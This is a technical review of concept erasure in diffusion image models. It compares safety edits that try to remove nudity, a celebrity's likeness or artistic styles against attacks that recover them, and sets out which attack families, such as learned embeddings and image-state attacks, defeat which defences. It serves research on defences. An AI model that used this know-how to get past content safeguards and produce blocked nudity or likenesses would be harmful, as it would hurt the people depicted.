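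The second term was added because adversarial training alone made the images worse. Against ESD, the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 73.24 per cent of attempts. Adversarial training cut this to 43.48 per cent but raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images lie from a reference set, from 18.18 to 26.48 (lower is better). Adding the harmless prompts brought FID back down to 19.88, but the attack's success rate rose to 64.79 per cent.

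Training the text encoder instead of the denoising network solved this, with an attack success rate of 21.13 per cent and an FID of 19.34. Some of that gain probably comes from the choice of component rather than the adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues applied ordinary ESD to the text encoder, without adversarial prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in only 3.52 per cent of attempts, although the model was nearly useless, with an FID of 59.10.

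RECE replaces the search with a calculation. Gong and colleagues start from a model edited with UCE and find the embedding for which the new key and value matrices give outputs closest to those the old matrices gave for the concept's name. This is another least-squares problem, so it has one exact answer. Erasing that embedding directly damaged unrelated pictures, so they added a penalty that keeps the embedding small. They use one round of finding and erasing an embedding for an artistic style and three for nudity, where embeddings from later rounds no longer produce nude images and erasing them would harm the model for no benefit. The whole edit changes 2.23 per cent of the denoising network's parameters.

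*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) searches more thoroughly, in two stages. In the first, it erases the concept from the denoising network, uses textual inversion to learn an embedding that brings the concept back, erases that embedding too, and repeats the cycle several times. The resulting model is hard to attack, but the repeated erasure badly degrades its other pictures, so STEREO keeps only the embeddings.

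The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept once. It builds on a formula for combining several prompts $p_j$ in one prediction:

$$\epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \sum_j \eta_j\,[\epsilon(z_t, p_j) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

A positive weight $\eta_j$ pulls the image towards a prompt and a negative one pushes it away. STEREO gives negative weights to the embeddings it collected and positive weights to harmless "anchor" concepts, which keep the model close to its original behaviour. Srivatsan and colleagues also tried the simpler method of erasing a list of synonyms. This worked for ordinary requests, but in their example a learned embedding still recovered the erased concept of a church.

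### What their developers tested

Gong and colleagues tested RECE only against attacks that search for prompts. In the nudity tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE in 65.49 per cent of attempts, P4D in 64.79 per cent and Ring-A-Bell in 13.38 per cent. RECE did better than UCE against all three, but it was clearly better than ESD only against Ring-A-Bell, which succeeded against ESD in 69.72 per cent of attempts.

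When Zhang and colleagues introduced AdvUnlearn, they tested it mostly with UnlearnDiffAtk, but they also reported its main weakness, which was to CCE, the learned-embedding attack. CCE recovered Van Gogh's style in 28 per cent of attempts, against 2 per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk. For nudity, CCE succeeded in 39.44 per cent of attempts and UnlearnDiffAtk in 21.13 per cent. For four kinds of object, the ranges were 24 to 48 per cent for CCE and 4 to 14 per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang and colleagues found this unsurprising, since CCE can use embeddings that match no word and so has far more possibilities to try.

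Srivatsan and colleagues used CCE as a central test, alongside UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. They showed that CCE could regenerate concepts that AdvUnlearn, RECE and RACE had erased.

Whether an attack counts as unseen depends on how the defence was trained. STEREO collects its embeddings by textual inversion, and CCE is a form of textual inversion, so a low rate under CCE shows that STEREO's training worked but not that it generalises. AdvUnlearn also searches among embeddings but tries only a small addition to an existing name, so CCE is a stronger attack of a similar kind to the one used in its training.

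### Seven attacks on Van Gogh's style

Xiang and colleagues published the broadest comparison in October 2026. They used several defences separately to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran the same seven attacks on each resulting model. PEZ, MMA, Ring-A-Bell (RAB), P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk (UDA) search for a prompt, CCE learns an embedding, and TINA+ acts on the image state without any text. An attack succeeded if a classifier with 129 painting categories ranked Van Gogh first. All figures are percentages, and the first column of figures shows how often ordinary requests for Van Gogh's style produced it.

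| Defence | Plain request | PEZ | MMA | RAB | P4D | UDA | CCE | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| RECE | 18 | 0 | 14 | 20 | 62 | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 |

AdvUnlearn stops almost every attack by the five prompt searches, which succeed 0 to 2 per cent of the time. But CCE succeeds 44 per cent of the time, not far below its 60 per cent against the undefended model, and TINA+ succeeds 68 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent. Xiang and colleagues seem to have made fifty attempts per attack on this style, so the difference for TINA+ is about four pictures and could be chance.

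ESD had no adversarial training, and prompt searches recover the style from it in up to 32 per cent of attempts, but CCE succeeds in only 8 per cent. A user worried about learned embeddings would therefore have been better off with ESD, the older method, than with AdvUnlearn. Adversarial training may not explain the difference, because the two methods also alter different components. ESD changes the denoising network, while AdvUnlearn, in its standard form, changes the text encoder.

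RECE fails in a different way. It looks for weak points during the edit, but even prompt searches often get through. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk recover the style in more than 60 per cent of attempts, about twice as often as from ESD, and plain requests succeed in 18 per cent of cases. RECE calculates only one embedding for a style, which may be too few.

STEREO has the best results in the table. CCE succeeds against it in only 4 per cent of attempts, as expected from STEREO's training. TINA+ still succeeds in 46 per cent, though this is well below the undefended rate. Four other erasure methods, FMN, AC, MACE and SPM, do no better than ESD against TINA+, which succeeds in 70 to 74 per cent of attempts. Only VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues developed themselves, holds against all seven attacks.

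Five of the seven attacks in the table belong to one family, so an average over all seven mostly reflects that family. On average, the attacks succeed slightly less often against AdvUnlearn (16 per cent of attempts) than against ESD (20 per cent). But an attacker who can choose the method would use the most effective one, and succeed in 68 per cent of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 60 per cent against ESD. The table covers only three of the five families of attack, as it leaves out fluent rewording and further training of the weights.

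### A famous face, and nudity

Xiang and colleagues repeated the tests with Taylor Swift's likeness and with nudity. They compared only the defences for which they had a suitable model, so the Taylor Swift columns below omit RECE and AdvUnlearn.

| Attack | Taylor Swift, no defence | Taylor Swift, ESD | Taylor Swift, STEREO | Nudity, no defence | Nudity, ESD | Nudity, RECE | Nudity, AdvUnlearn | Nudity, STEREO |
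|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 38 | 0 | 35.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PEZ | 38 | 2 | 0 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMA | 42 | 2 | 0 | 34.8 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| RAB | 56 | 12 | 0 | 70.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| P4D | 100 | 98 | 0 | 40.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UDA | 100 | 98 | 0 | 39.8 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| CCE | 84 | 76 | 0 | 3.5 | 46.5 | 21.8 | 49.3 | 0.7 |
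| TINA+ | 100 | 96 | 94 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 41.5 | 44.9 | 47.5 |

The result for text-free recovery holds for both concepts, and more strongly than for Van Gogh's style, which STEREO partly protected. STEREO reduces the success rate of every other attack on the celebrity's likeness to zero, but TINA+ still succeeds in 94 per cent of attempts. For nudity, TINA+ does about as well against all four defences as against the undefended model.

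ESD's advantage under learned embeddings disappears. For nudity, CCE succeeds about equally often against ESD and AdvUnlearn. For the celebrity, CCE succeeds in 76 per cent of attempts against ESD, and ESD barely hinders the stronger prompt searches either. How well a method resists an attack evidently depends on both the concept and the training.

Although SalUn has no adversarial training, it reduced the success rate of all six text and embedding attacks on nudity to zero, including CCE. However, its FID was 31.1, compared with 14.0 for the undefended model and 15.7 for STEREO, so a general loss of image quality may explain part of that resistance. TINA+ succeeded against SalUn in 47.5 per cent of attempts.

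CCE produced nudity less often on the undefended model than on the model from which ESD had erased the concept. Other teams' results suggest that this happened because CCE worked badly on the undefended model in this run, not because erasure made nudity easier to reach. Xiang and colleagues used a vision-language model to check for recognisable explicit nudity, because they found that the usual detector, NudeNet, often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. This stricter check cannot explain the difference, since they applied it to both models.

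### Do other teams find the same?

Xiang and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since weaknesses in rival methods make VisualErase look better. They also created TINA+, the attack that distinguishes VisualErase from the other defences. Independent tests of the same defences are therefore important.

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) provide the fullest one in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*. They too are promoting their own defence, though a different one. They ran UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE against three concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table gives the success rates in per cent.

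| Defence | Van Gogh, UDA | Van Gogh, CCE | Nudity, UDA | Nudity, CCE | Garbage truck, UDA | Garbage truck, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 65.5 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 97.1 |
| ESD | 35.9 | 27.2 | 44.2 | 86.1 | 40.0 | 93.8 |
| RECE | 64.5 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| RACE | 2.8 | 95.5 | 32.2 | 84.0 | 15.9 | 92.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.0 | 54.9 | 5.4 | 67.7 | 2.0 | 91.3 |
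| STEREO | 0.0 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

The main findings agree. AdvUnlearn resists UnlearnDiffAtk but fails under CCE on every concept. For Van Gogh, ESD again does better than AdvUnlearn under CCE and worse, by a similar margin, under UnlearnDiffAtk. For nudity, ESD does worse than AdvUnlearn under CCE. For the garbage truck, CCE succeeds in more than 90 per cent of attempts against every defence in the table except STEREO.

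In this run, CCE recovered nudity from the undefended model in 84.9 per cent of attempts, so ESD gave no protection against CCE but did not make the model noticeably worse. The 3.5 per cent that Xiang and colleagues report probably results from a peculiarity of their test.

RACE, introduced in *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024), also uses adversarial training. It searches for a small shift in the concept's embedding that restores the erased pictures, working at a single denoising step to save time, then trains the denoising network to treat the whole neighbourhood of the concept as erased. This lowered the success rate of the leading white-box prompt attack on nudity by 30 percentage points. In the test by Saha and colleagues, however, CCE recovered Van Gogh's style from the RACE-defended model in 95.5 per cent of attempts, more often than from the undefended model. Training against small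 shifts in the concept's embedding apparently does little to stop an attack that uses an embedding further away.

*BARRIER* (2026), which presents a defence without adversarial training, reports the same reversal between attack families in its nudity tests. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 3.40 per cent of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 37.89 per cent against BARRIER, whereas CCE succeeded in 66.31 per cent against AdvUnlearn and 13.68 per cent against BARRIER. Both attacks succeeded in 4.21 per cent of attempts against STEREO. *SuMa* (2025) likewise reports that AdvUnlearn and RACE remain vulnerable to CCE and that STEREO withstands it with some loss of image quality. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) found that STEREO suppresses CCE strongly but damages concepts that the model should have kept.

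Each of these papers promotes a new defence, so none is a neutral source. But their developers gain nothing by agreeing on how rival defences rank against each other, and Zhang and colleagues reported the gap in AdvUnlearn against their own interest. The weakness to learned embeddings is therefore well established. The TINA+ results lack this kind of support, because Saha and colleagues used only attacks that enter through a prompt or an embedding.

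The direction of the gaps is much more certain than their size. CCE's success rate against AdvUnlearn for nudity ranges from 39 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' test to 68 per cent in Saha and colleagues'. For garbage trucks, the same teams report 44 and 91 per cent respectively. Gong and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk recovers nudity from RECE in 65.49 per cent of attempts, while Xiang and colleagues report 2.1 per cent. Xiang and colleagues used a stricter judge, which also gave the undefended model a low rate. Comparisons between defences are therefore more reliable within one study than across several.

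Even the results for prompt searches depend on how a team sets up the defence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared methods that all change the denoising network, so they used the version of AdvUnlearn that trains that network instead of the text encoder. P4D recovered nudity from this version in 80.14 per cent of attempts, and UnlearnDiffAtk did so in 64.79 per cent. The second figure matches the one Zhang and colleagues published for that version, so it may not be a new measurement. Still, the two versions of AdvUnlearn differ greatly in strength. Li and colleagues also report that P4D recovers nudity from STEREO in 45.77 per cent of attempts, whereas Xiang and colleagues report no successes. This difference leaves some doubt about how well STEREO resists even the kinds of attack it should handle best.

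### Do attacks that need the weights matter?

CCE and TINA+ both require white-box access, which users of a closed service do not have. Kim and colleagues concentrated on prompt attacks because services such as Midjourney rely mainly on text prompts. On this view, an operator should care about AdvUnlearn's 0 to 2 per cent for Van Gogh but not about its failures under CCE and TINA+.

The objection is largely right for a closed service that accepts only text. If the service also let customers upload learned embeddings, CCE would become a practical concern. A service that edits users' pictures also lets them influence the image state, although they still could not run TINA+. The objection also weakens some of the evidence for AdvUnlearn, because P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need the weights too. An outsider could use them against a closed service only if a prompt found on an open model happened to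 work on the service's model as well.

The stronger reply is that CCE and TINA+ are fair tests if developers choose erasure over filters to withstand people who have the model's weights. An operator who controls the system can check every prompt and picture, and can improve those checks without changing the model. But Srivatsan and colleagues note that filtering finished images works only while the user has no access to the model. Gong and colleagues, like the developers of ESD, favour erasure because users of an open model can remove filters and guidance.

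This reply has limits, because a closed service may use erasure as a second layer behind its filters, where resistance to prompts is valuable in itself. When a model is released openly, a determined person also has easier options than any of these attacks. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in most of these experiments, is already public in its original form, so anyone who wants the erased concept can use the unedited version. Erasure can keep a concept from such a person only if the developer applies it before the first release and never publishes the original weights.

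AdvUnlearn is also easy to remove from a model with public weights, because its standard version trains only the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. Zhang and colleagues present the trained encoder as a part that users can plug into other models. For nudity, it lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 95.74 to 16.20 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 90.14 to 61.27 per cent on DreamShaper, a less similar model. But users can replace the encoder as easily as they can add it, so AdvUnlearn protects only those who choose to keep it, a weakness it shares with the filters that erasure was supposed to improve on.

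## Is an erased concept gone, or only harder to reach?

STEREO blocks nearly every attack that enters through text or a learned embedding, but TINA+, which uses no text, recovered the erased concept from models edited with STEREO in 46 to 94 per cent of attempts. This gap suggests that the edited model can still generate the concept, and that erasure has mainly stopped the concept's name from triggering it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues examined whether this is true of erasure in general in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then looked for each erased concept using several unrelated techniques, which they call probes.

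An ordinary prompt cannot show whether an erased concept is gone or only harder to reach. If a developer erases dogs and then asks for a dog, the model usually returns a coherent picture of something else. An unedited model also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters, so the result shows only that the word "dog" no longer produces a dog.

### Avoidance and destruction

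Lu and colleagues propose two ways in which erasure could work. They can be set out with Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of a picture $x$ given a prompt $c$ into two factors:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, is the chance that the model generates $x$ without a prompt. The second measures how well $x$ fits the prompt, and classifier-free guidance gives this factor more weight.

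In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the second factor. The word "dog" no longer steers the image towards dogs, but the model can still draw a dog as well as before. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of dogs. The word may still steer the image in the right direction, but the model can no longer draw a dog and produces something similar instead.

If the model has only learned to avoid the concept, attacks that don't depend on the concept's name should often bring it back. If the concept has been destroyed, no attack should recover it, and the model should also get worse at drawing related concepts, because the edit has changed what it can draw.

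Five of the seven methods are familiar: UCE, RECE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. The other two are blunter. Gradient ascent takes pictures of the concept and runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at producing them. Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to be better at the concept, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0)$$

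Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for those of the specially trained copy, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the edit.

The team had no new defence to promote. It included developers of ESD, UCE and Task Vector, so reporting poor results for ESD and UCE was against its own interest.

### The same models under different probes

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects, including a church, a chainsaw and a garbage truck, and three art styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They measured the share of pictures for which an image classifier's first guess was the erased concept, and also CLIP similarity, a score for how well a picture matches a text. According to their appendix, the classifier results cover only the objects, and CLIP similarity is used instead for the styles.

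Two probes search for an input that brings the concept back. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for tokens, and textual inversion learns an embedding. Diffusion completion supplies visual context instead. The original model begins a picture of the concept, and the edited model takes over after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps. The noise probe keeps the ordinary prompt and adds extra randomness during generation, which can then reach regions it would normally miss.

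The table gives the classifier results in per cent. In every column except the last, a high figure means the erased concept came back. The last column shows how often the edited model could still draw concepts that were not erased.

| Method | Plain request | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Added noise | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
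| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

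The results for RECE show most clearly that how well a concept seems to be erased depends on the test. The concept returned in 7.2 per cent of cases under UnlearnDiffAtk, which made RECE look about as robust as gradient ascent. The rate was 58.2 per cent under textual inversion and 45.4 per cent when the edited model completed a picture after ten steps. STEREO's rate rose from 3.7 per cent under UnlearnDiffAtk to 21.2 per cent in the same completion test. Both changes are far larger than the spread of at most 3.1 points that Lu and colleagues report for these figures.

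No single probe worked best against every erasure method. Textual inversion recovered the erased concept most often from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, while ten-step completion did so from ESD-u and STEREO. Added noise had the highest recovery rate for Task Vector, though narrowly, and UnlearnDiffAtk had the highest for gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues call textual inversion the strongest probe overall, which is fair as an average, but a developer who tested STEREO with only that probe would have missed the method's largest failure.

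ESD may look somewhat weaker here than it is. Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps, against 1,000 in the original recipe.

The last column shows that the more thorough methods also damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts. For each erased concept, Lu and colleagues asked the edited model for pictures of the other twelve. In the completion test, the classifier recognised 78.0 per cent of the unedited model's completions of its own pictures, so UCE's 75.0 per cent on unrelated concepts suggests little damage. STEREO and gradient ascent scored about 52 per cent, roughly a third below the unedited model. Gradient ascent did this much damage even though Lu and colleagues kept its training short to protect the model, and even shorter for two of the objects.

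This general damage is too small to explain the low recovery rates. It can lower them, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly, whether or not it has lost that concept in particular. But if damage were the only difference between gradient ascent and UCE, textual inversion should have succeeded against gradient ascent about two thirds as often as against UCE, or in roughly 50 per cent of attempts, rather than the 0.6 per cent observed.

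### How much of the concept does the probe supply?

When a probe brings back an erased concept, the concept may have been in the edited model all along, or the probe may have put it there. This is hardest to tell with textual inversion, which can introduce concepts the model never had. An embedding learned from pictures of a church could make a model draw churches even if the edit had removed that concept. The prohibited picture appears either way, so the difference is irrelevant to someone worried about attacks, but it matters a good deal for the claim that the knowledge was never removed.

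In completion, the edited model takes over after the original model has run ten steps and settled some of the layout. This head start is not enough by itself to produce the concept, which appeared in only 3.2 per cent of the pictures finished by the gradient ascent model. The UCE model reached 62.1 per cent with the same head start, so it must contribute much of the concept itself. Lu and colleagues also show a painting in Van Gogh's style re-emerging from the UCE model after only five steps by the original.

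In the other test with visual context, inpainting, the edited model fills in a square cut from the middle of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7 to 69.1 per cent of the pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7 per cent for the undefended model. By this measure every method fails, and the differences between them are small.

The accuracy figures are misleading because the classifier saw the whole picture. The missing square measured 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, about 19 per cent of the area. A classifier can often recognise a garbage truck from the other 81 per cent, whatever the model paints in the gap. The tables include no score for pictures with the gap left blank, which would have shown how much of the accuracy came from what the model painted.

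CLIP similarity is the better guide here, because Lu and colleagues calculated it only inside the square. The undefended model scored 29.5. UCE, ESD-x and RECE scored between 26 and 27, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. These scores separate the methods a little, but each has a standard deviation of 2 to 3.5 points, about as large as most of the gaps. The pictures give firmer evidence in individual cases. Task Vector, for example, withstood textual inversion well but still filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

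The noise probe adds only randomness, so a concept that returns under it must have come from the edited model. This makes the probe the study's clearest evidence of leftover knowledge. Its rates overstate how often a single picture would show the concept, though, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept. The 30.7 per cent rate for ESD-x means that the best of 24 pictures showed the concept about three times in ten.

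A smaller comparison in the appendix may matter more in practice. The standard tests used a deterministic sampler, which adds no randomness during the denoising steps, and the erased concepts almost never appeared. With two ordinary samplers that do add randomness, the concept returned in about 20 per cent of cases for ESD-x, 17 to 18 per cent for UCE and 13 to 14 per cent for ESD-u. Extra noise raised these rates to 30.7, 21.9 and 27.7 per cent respectively. The increase for UCE is small enough that picking the best of many pictures could explain it, if the ordinary samplers did not have the same advantage. Anyone using another common sampler could therefore have found much of what the noise probe found.

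### Do the methods fall into two groups?

Four of the seven methods fit the theory well. With UCE and both versions of ESD, every kind of probe brought the concept back and most unrelated concepts survived, as the theory predicts for avoidance. Gradient ascent kept recovery below 7 per cent in every column of the table and did heavy damage elsewhere, as the theory predicts for destruction.

Lu and colleagues also examined how a concept changes as the erasure gets stronger. They prompted for the concept at successive strengths and measured how far the pictures had moved, in CLIP's embedding space, from those of the original model. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance grew steadily and the pictures tended to converge on one consistent replacement. With ESD, the distance levelled off and the replacements varied, much like pictures made with no prompt. These results agree with the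 two accounts, but they accept that the test can fail, because a method that only avoids a concept may also produce the same substitute for every request.

Task Vector and STEREO don't fit either account cleanly. Task Vector appears to destroy the concept when Lu and colleagues trace the erasure, and in textual inversion and completion. But it can still fill in *Starry Night*, and its 11.0 per cent under added noise is close to RECE's 13.0. STEREO's final edit uses a version of the guidance formula, which would suggest avoidance, yet it resisted added noise better than gradient ascent did. Its weakness appeared only when the original model had completed ten steps. Its CLIP similarity, which also covers the art styles, was then 27.8, close to ESD-u's 27.5.

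In the published version of the study, Lu and colleagues added a probe: they trained a small classifier to recognise the erased concept in the latent, then used it to steer generation towards the concept. According to Paper Notes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a web summary of the published paper, steering recovered the concept from Task Vector in 30.2 per cent of cases, nearly three times Task Vector's highest rate in the table above. The rate for STEREO was 5.8 per cent, or 20.3 per cent with added noise, and for gradient ascent it was about 4 per cent in both tests. The classifier brings in outside knowledge of what the concept looks like, so some of the recovery may come from the classifier rather than the erased model. But the same steering recovered little from gradient ascent, so Task Vector probably leaves more of the concept behind than the earlier probes had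 shown.

The data therefore support a scale better than two groups. UCE and ESD-x sit near one end and gradient ascent near the other, and where a method falls in between depends partly on the probe. The researchers have moved some way towards this view. In an early workshop paper, Kriplani, Gandikota and colleagues reported a dichotomy. In the NeurIPS version, Lu and colleagues instead propose "two conceptual models", and on the project's website they conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. That conclusion is well supported for the methods they tested, and it agrees with *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), which found that erased concepts often return after light further training.

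The evidence for the mechanism is still indirect, since every probe evaluates finished pictures rather than measuring $p(x)$. A low score on all of them could mean that the concept is gone, or that nobody has yet tried the right probe.

### A low score without destruction

A later defence shows that this is a real possibility. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* introduces a method called HiRM, which changes only the first of the text encoder's stacked blocks. Earlier research had traced visual attributes such as style to that block. Changing its output directly damaged other concepts, so HiRM sets its training target at the last block, where the encoder has combined the words into a full meaning. The random version, HiRM-R, minimises

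$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - k\,r_t \rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the last block's output for token $t$ of a prompt that names the concept, $r_t$ is a random direction and $k$ sets the strength. After training, the concept's name produces an embedding that points nowhere in particular. A second version, HiRM-S, aims for a related and more general meaning, such as "painting" in place of "Van Gogh".

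HiRM's developers ran two of the probes from Lu and colleagues on HiRM-S, using the same thirteen concepts. The erased concept returned in 9.4 per cent of cases in the five-step completion test and 7.0 per cent under added noise. For RECE, which edits the denoising network, the figures had been 36.5 and 13.0 per cent. By the reasoning above, HiRM-S seems closer than RECE to destroying the concept.

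HiRM avoids a concept by design rather than removing it, because it leaves the denoising network unchanged. Everything the network had learned about drawing churches or chainsaws is still there, and restoring the original text encoder would make it available again. HiRM probably does well on both probes because they still use the ordinary prompt, whose meaning it has scrambled. In the completion test, the scrambled embedding may even pull the half-finished picture away from the concept. These probes can expose leftover knowledge, but their failure to do so does not show that the knowledge is gone.

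The comparison between HiRM-S and the older methods also has weak points. HiRM's developers ran only their own method and took the figures for the others from Lu and colleagues. They report that HiRM-S drew unrelated concepts correctly in 81.1 per cent of cases, whereas the unedited model in the earlier study managed 78.0 per cent when finishing its own pictures. Erasing one concept should not make a model better at drawing others, so the two studies' tests probably differ. HiRM's developers also report results only for completion after five steps. STEREO passed that test too, with 3.2 per cent, but reached 21.2 per cent after ten steps.

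HiRM's developers tested its erasure of nudity with text attacks instead of these probes, and the results again varied with the attack. Ring-A-Bell succeeded in at most about 1 per cent of attempts against HiRM-S, compared with roughly 90 to 96 per cent against the undefended model. MMA's success rate fell from roughly 68 to 3.3 per cent, and UnlearnDiffAtk's from roughly 78 to 19.0 per cent.

Because HiRM acts on the text encoder, developers can combine it with methods that edit the denoising network. On the newer FLUX.1 model, one version of Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 41.1 per cent of attempts against ESD alone, and adding HiRM-R cut this to 12.6 per cent. But combining HiRM with AC, the method that maps a concept onto a more general one, raised MMA's success rate from 3.2 to 4.4 per cent. All of these attacks enter through the prompt, so the results cannot show whether two avoidance methods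 together protect against an attack on the image state.

Other researchers have adopted the distinction between hiding and destroying a concept more readily than the tests for it. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, from October 2026, describes early methods as hiding concepts rather than destroying them, and discusses inpainting and completion as ways to find what remains. It tests robustness only with UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE, both applied to nudity. These attacks search for an input, so they cannot show whether the method hides the concept or destroys it.

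### Probing from inside the model

Lu and colleagues tested only objects and styles. They note that abstract ideas such as violence were beyond their scope. They also did not test nudity, the concept developers most often want to erase.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nudity, among other concepts, in a different way. Its audit changes the denoising network's activations, the values the network computes while making a picture, without changing the prompt or the weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Shi and colleagues compared the original and edited models to find features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They then added the original model's response back into the edited model and checked whether the concept reappeared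 in new scenes.

They tried this on six erasure methods and thirteen concepts. For three of the methods, the table shows how often (in per cent) a detector found the concept again.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 |
| Seurat's style | 94 | 55 | 78 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Monet's style | 0 | 0 | 0 |
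| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 |

Nudity came back in about half to three quarters of cases, so the earlier finding extends beyond harmless objects. ESD-u resisted recovery better than ESD-x for most concepts, as in most of Lu and colleagues' tests. ESD-x and UCE change only the cross-attention layers, and Shi and colleagues found that recovery after such edits was concentrated in objects and nudity.

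The differences between concepts are harder to explain. Under the same erasure methods, Seurat's style returned easily but Monet's never did. Monet was a poor test case because the detector recognised his style in only 47 per cent of the original model's pictures. For Van Gogh and Pikachu, the concept may have been removed more thoroughly, or the audit may have added the wrong features or too little of them. Shi and colleagues warn that a failure to recover a concept is evidence only about the particular change they tested.

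The successful recoveries also call for caution, because the added response comes from the original model and could carry the concept with it. In a control test, equally strong changes to randomly chosen features brought the concepts in the table back in at most 6 per cent of cases. Recovery therefore depends on which features are changed, not on disturbing the model in general. The control does not show how much of the resulting picture came from the edited model itself. The recovery rates are also somewhat generous, because each is the better result of two ways of choosing where to intervene, and some of the pictures that the detector accepted showed only a texture or a part of the object.

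*M-ErasureBench* (2025) faces the same ambiguity because it starts generation from an image state calculated from a real picture of the concept, which already contains information about the concept that was supposed to be erased. The benchmark varies both the prompt and the tester's access to the edited model. In the white-box version, the tester calculates the image state with the edited model itself, and in the black-box version, with a public model of the same design. The black-box version matters for closed services that let users edit pictures, because even if the edited weights were secret, someone could prepare the image state elsewhere and use it if the service accepted it.

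## Why does protection against one attack family not carry over to another?

Starting generation from a picture of an erased concept can bring the concept back, even in a model that resists almost every prompt attack. This usually happens because the developers did not account for such starting points when they trained or edited the model. Training directly changes how a model behaves on the inputs its objective covers, and affects other inputs only as a side effect. This explains much of the pattern in the attack results, though more specific causes also contribute.

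### What adversarial training optimises

A developer who uses adversarial training chooses a set of attacks, $A$, and then tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(\theta, a)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L(\theta, a)$ is large when attack $a$ recovers the concept. The inner maximum is a search for the attack in $A$ that works best against the current weights. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to defeat that attack, and the two steps alternate. If training succeeds, the loss is low for the worst attack in $A$ and therefore for every other attack in $A$. The formula has no term for an attack outside $A$.

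Protection can still spread beyond $A$, because different attacks often depend on the same weights. Suppose that $a^*$ is the worst attack the search has found, and that training takes a small step of size $s$ against it. The loss for some other attack $b$ then changes by approximately

$$-s\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, b)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, a^*)$$

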